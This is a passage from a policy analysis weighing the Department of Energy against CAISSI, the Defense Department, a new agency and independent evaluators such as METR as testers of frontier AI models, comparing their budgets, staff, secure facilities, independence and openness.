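Even a 40 percent chance of success could be good enough if every alternative were worse. The main alternatives are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Defense Department, a new agency, and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Commerce center recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The table compares the alternatives mainly as testers and includes DOE for reference.

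| Institution | Staff | Budget | Secure facilities | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Weapons scientists and computing experts, mostly contractors | Billions overall, with no separate public figure for AI testing | Classified laboratories and supercomputers | Useful nuclear testing with secret results, and large construction overruns |
| CAISSI | AI specialists, with no permanent director | $10 million a year | Would probably need partners for weapons tests | Public evaluations, though it has stopped publishing some |
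| Defense Department | Large military and technical workforce | $831 billion proposed for fiscal year 2026 | Many classified sites | Five entries on GAO's high-risk list |
| New agency | None yet | Whatever Congress provides | Would have to build or borrow them | None |
| Independent evaluators | AI researchers | Mostly private money | Rarely suitable for nuclear secrets | Published tests, usually with the developer's consent |

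CAISI is the obvious rival, because testing AI is its main job, but it is tiny. Its annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP put CAISI's funds at about $15 million, including its share of a loan, and estimated that it needs at least $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI plan. IFP also assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people for a year if the centre spent nothing on computing.

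The centre may get more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. The administration requested $27 million for the centre for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The Department of Energy requested $77.4 million for its inspector general alone in 2027, after cuts.

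The centre's leadership is also unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, also left quickly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Even if it does, the centre could still lose independence.

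DOE may have a small advantage here because most of its testers work for universities and companies. The White House cannot reassign a Livermore physicist as easily as it can a Commerce official. But the president can also fire the energy secretary, who could end a testing programme or keep its results from other agencies.

CAISI used to be clearly more open than NNSA. In June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross asking for the centre to publish its evaluations again. The centre still publishes some work. Its parent agency, NIST, which sets technical standards, lists material on recent Chinese models and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, which is open for comment until February 2027. Other researchers can at least criticise a published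 method, which they can't do with NNSA's secret tests.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, it is harder for outsiders to judge who is responsible for what.

The Defense Department has more money than any of the others. IFP calculated that $84 million is less than an hour of the department's proposed budget. It also has classified sites and experience with cyberattacks. But its record on large purchases is no better than DOE's, so moving an AI building project there to avoid overruns would make little sense. The department wants AI for its own weapons and planning, which could make it reluctant to report a flaw in a model its commanders already use. It would still need DOE's help with nuclear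 tests, because DOE's laboratories design the warheads.

A new agency could choose its own staff and avoid DOE's old habits. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 and made it far larger than the American one, so a government can build a testing body quickly if it funds it. IFP calculates that matching Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget would cost the United States $850 million a year. NNSA is a less encouraging precedent, since the 2014 panel judged that creating it had failed as a reform. But NNSA kept the old sites and contracts, and a new AI agency could start without them.

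Independent evaluators such as METR do not answer to an energy secretary who is also promoting AI. They can concentrate on dangers such as loss of control, which they can study without a nuclear clearance. Their weakness is access. Unless a law requires cooperation, a company can refuse to let them test a model or can set conditions on what they publish. They also cannot legally see nuclear weapons secrets unless the government clears them.

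For nuclear tests, every alternative would probably have to borrow DOE's scientists. IFP expects CAISSI to develop tests that need weapons expertise with DOE or the Department of Homeland Security. Luján's bill would have NIST and DOE create shared testbeds, some of them classified, and NIST would contribute its experience in managing AI risk. This could correct DOE's weakness in supervision, because a laboratory's methods could be questioned by Commerce officials who have clearances but haven't built their careers around its contracts. Doing that along with all their other work would take far more than 43 people. DOE isn't the only source of expertise on hacking or loss of control, so a properly funded CAISSI would be at least as good a choice as DOE to lead those tests, provided it could publish results that embarrassed the White House.
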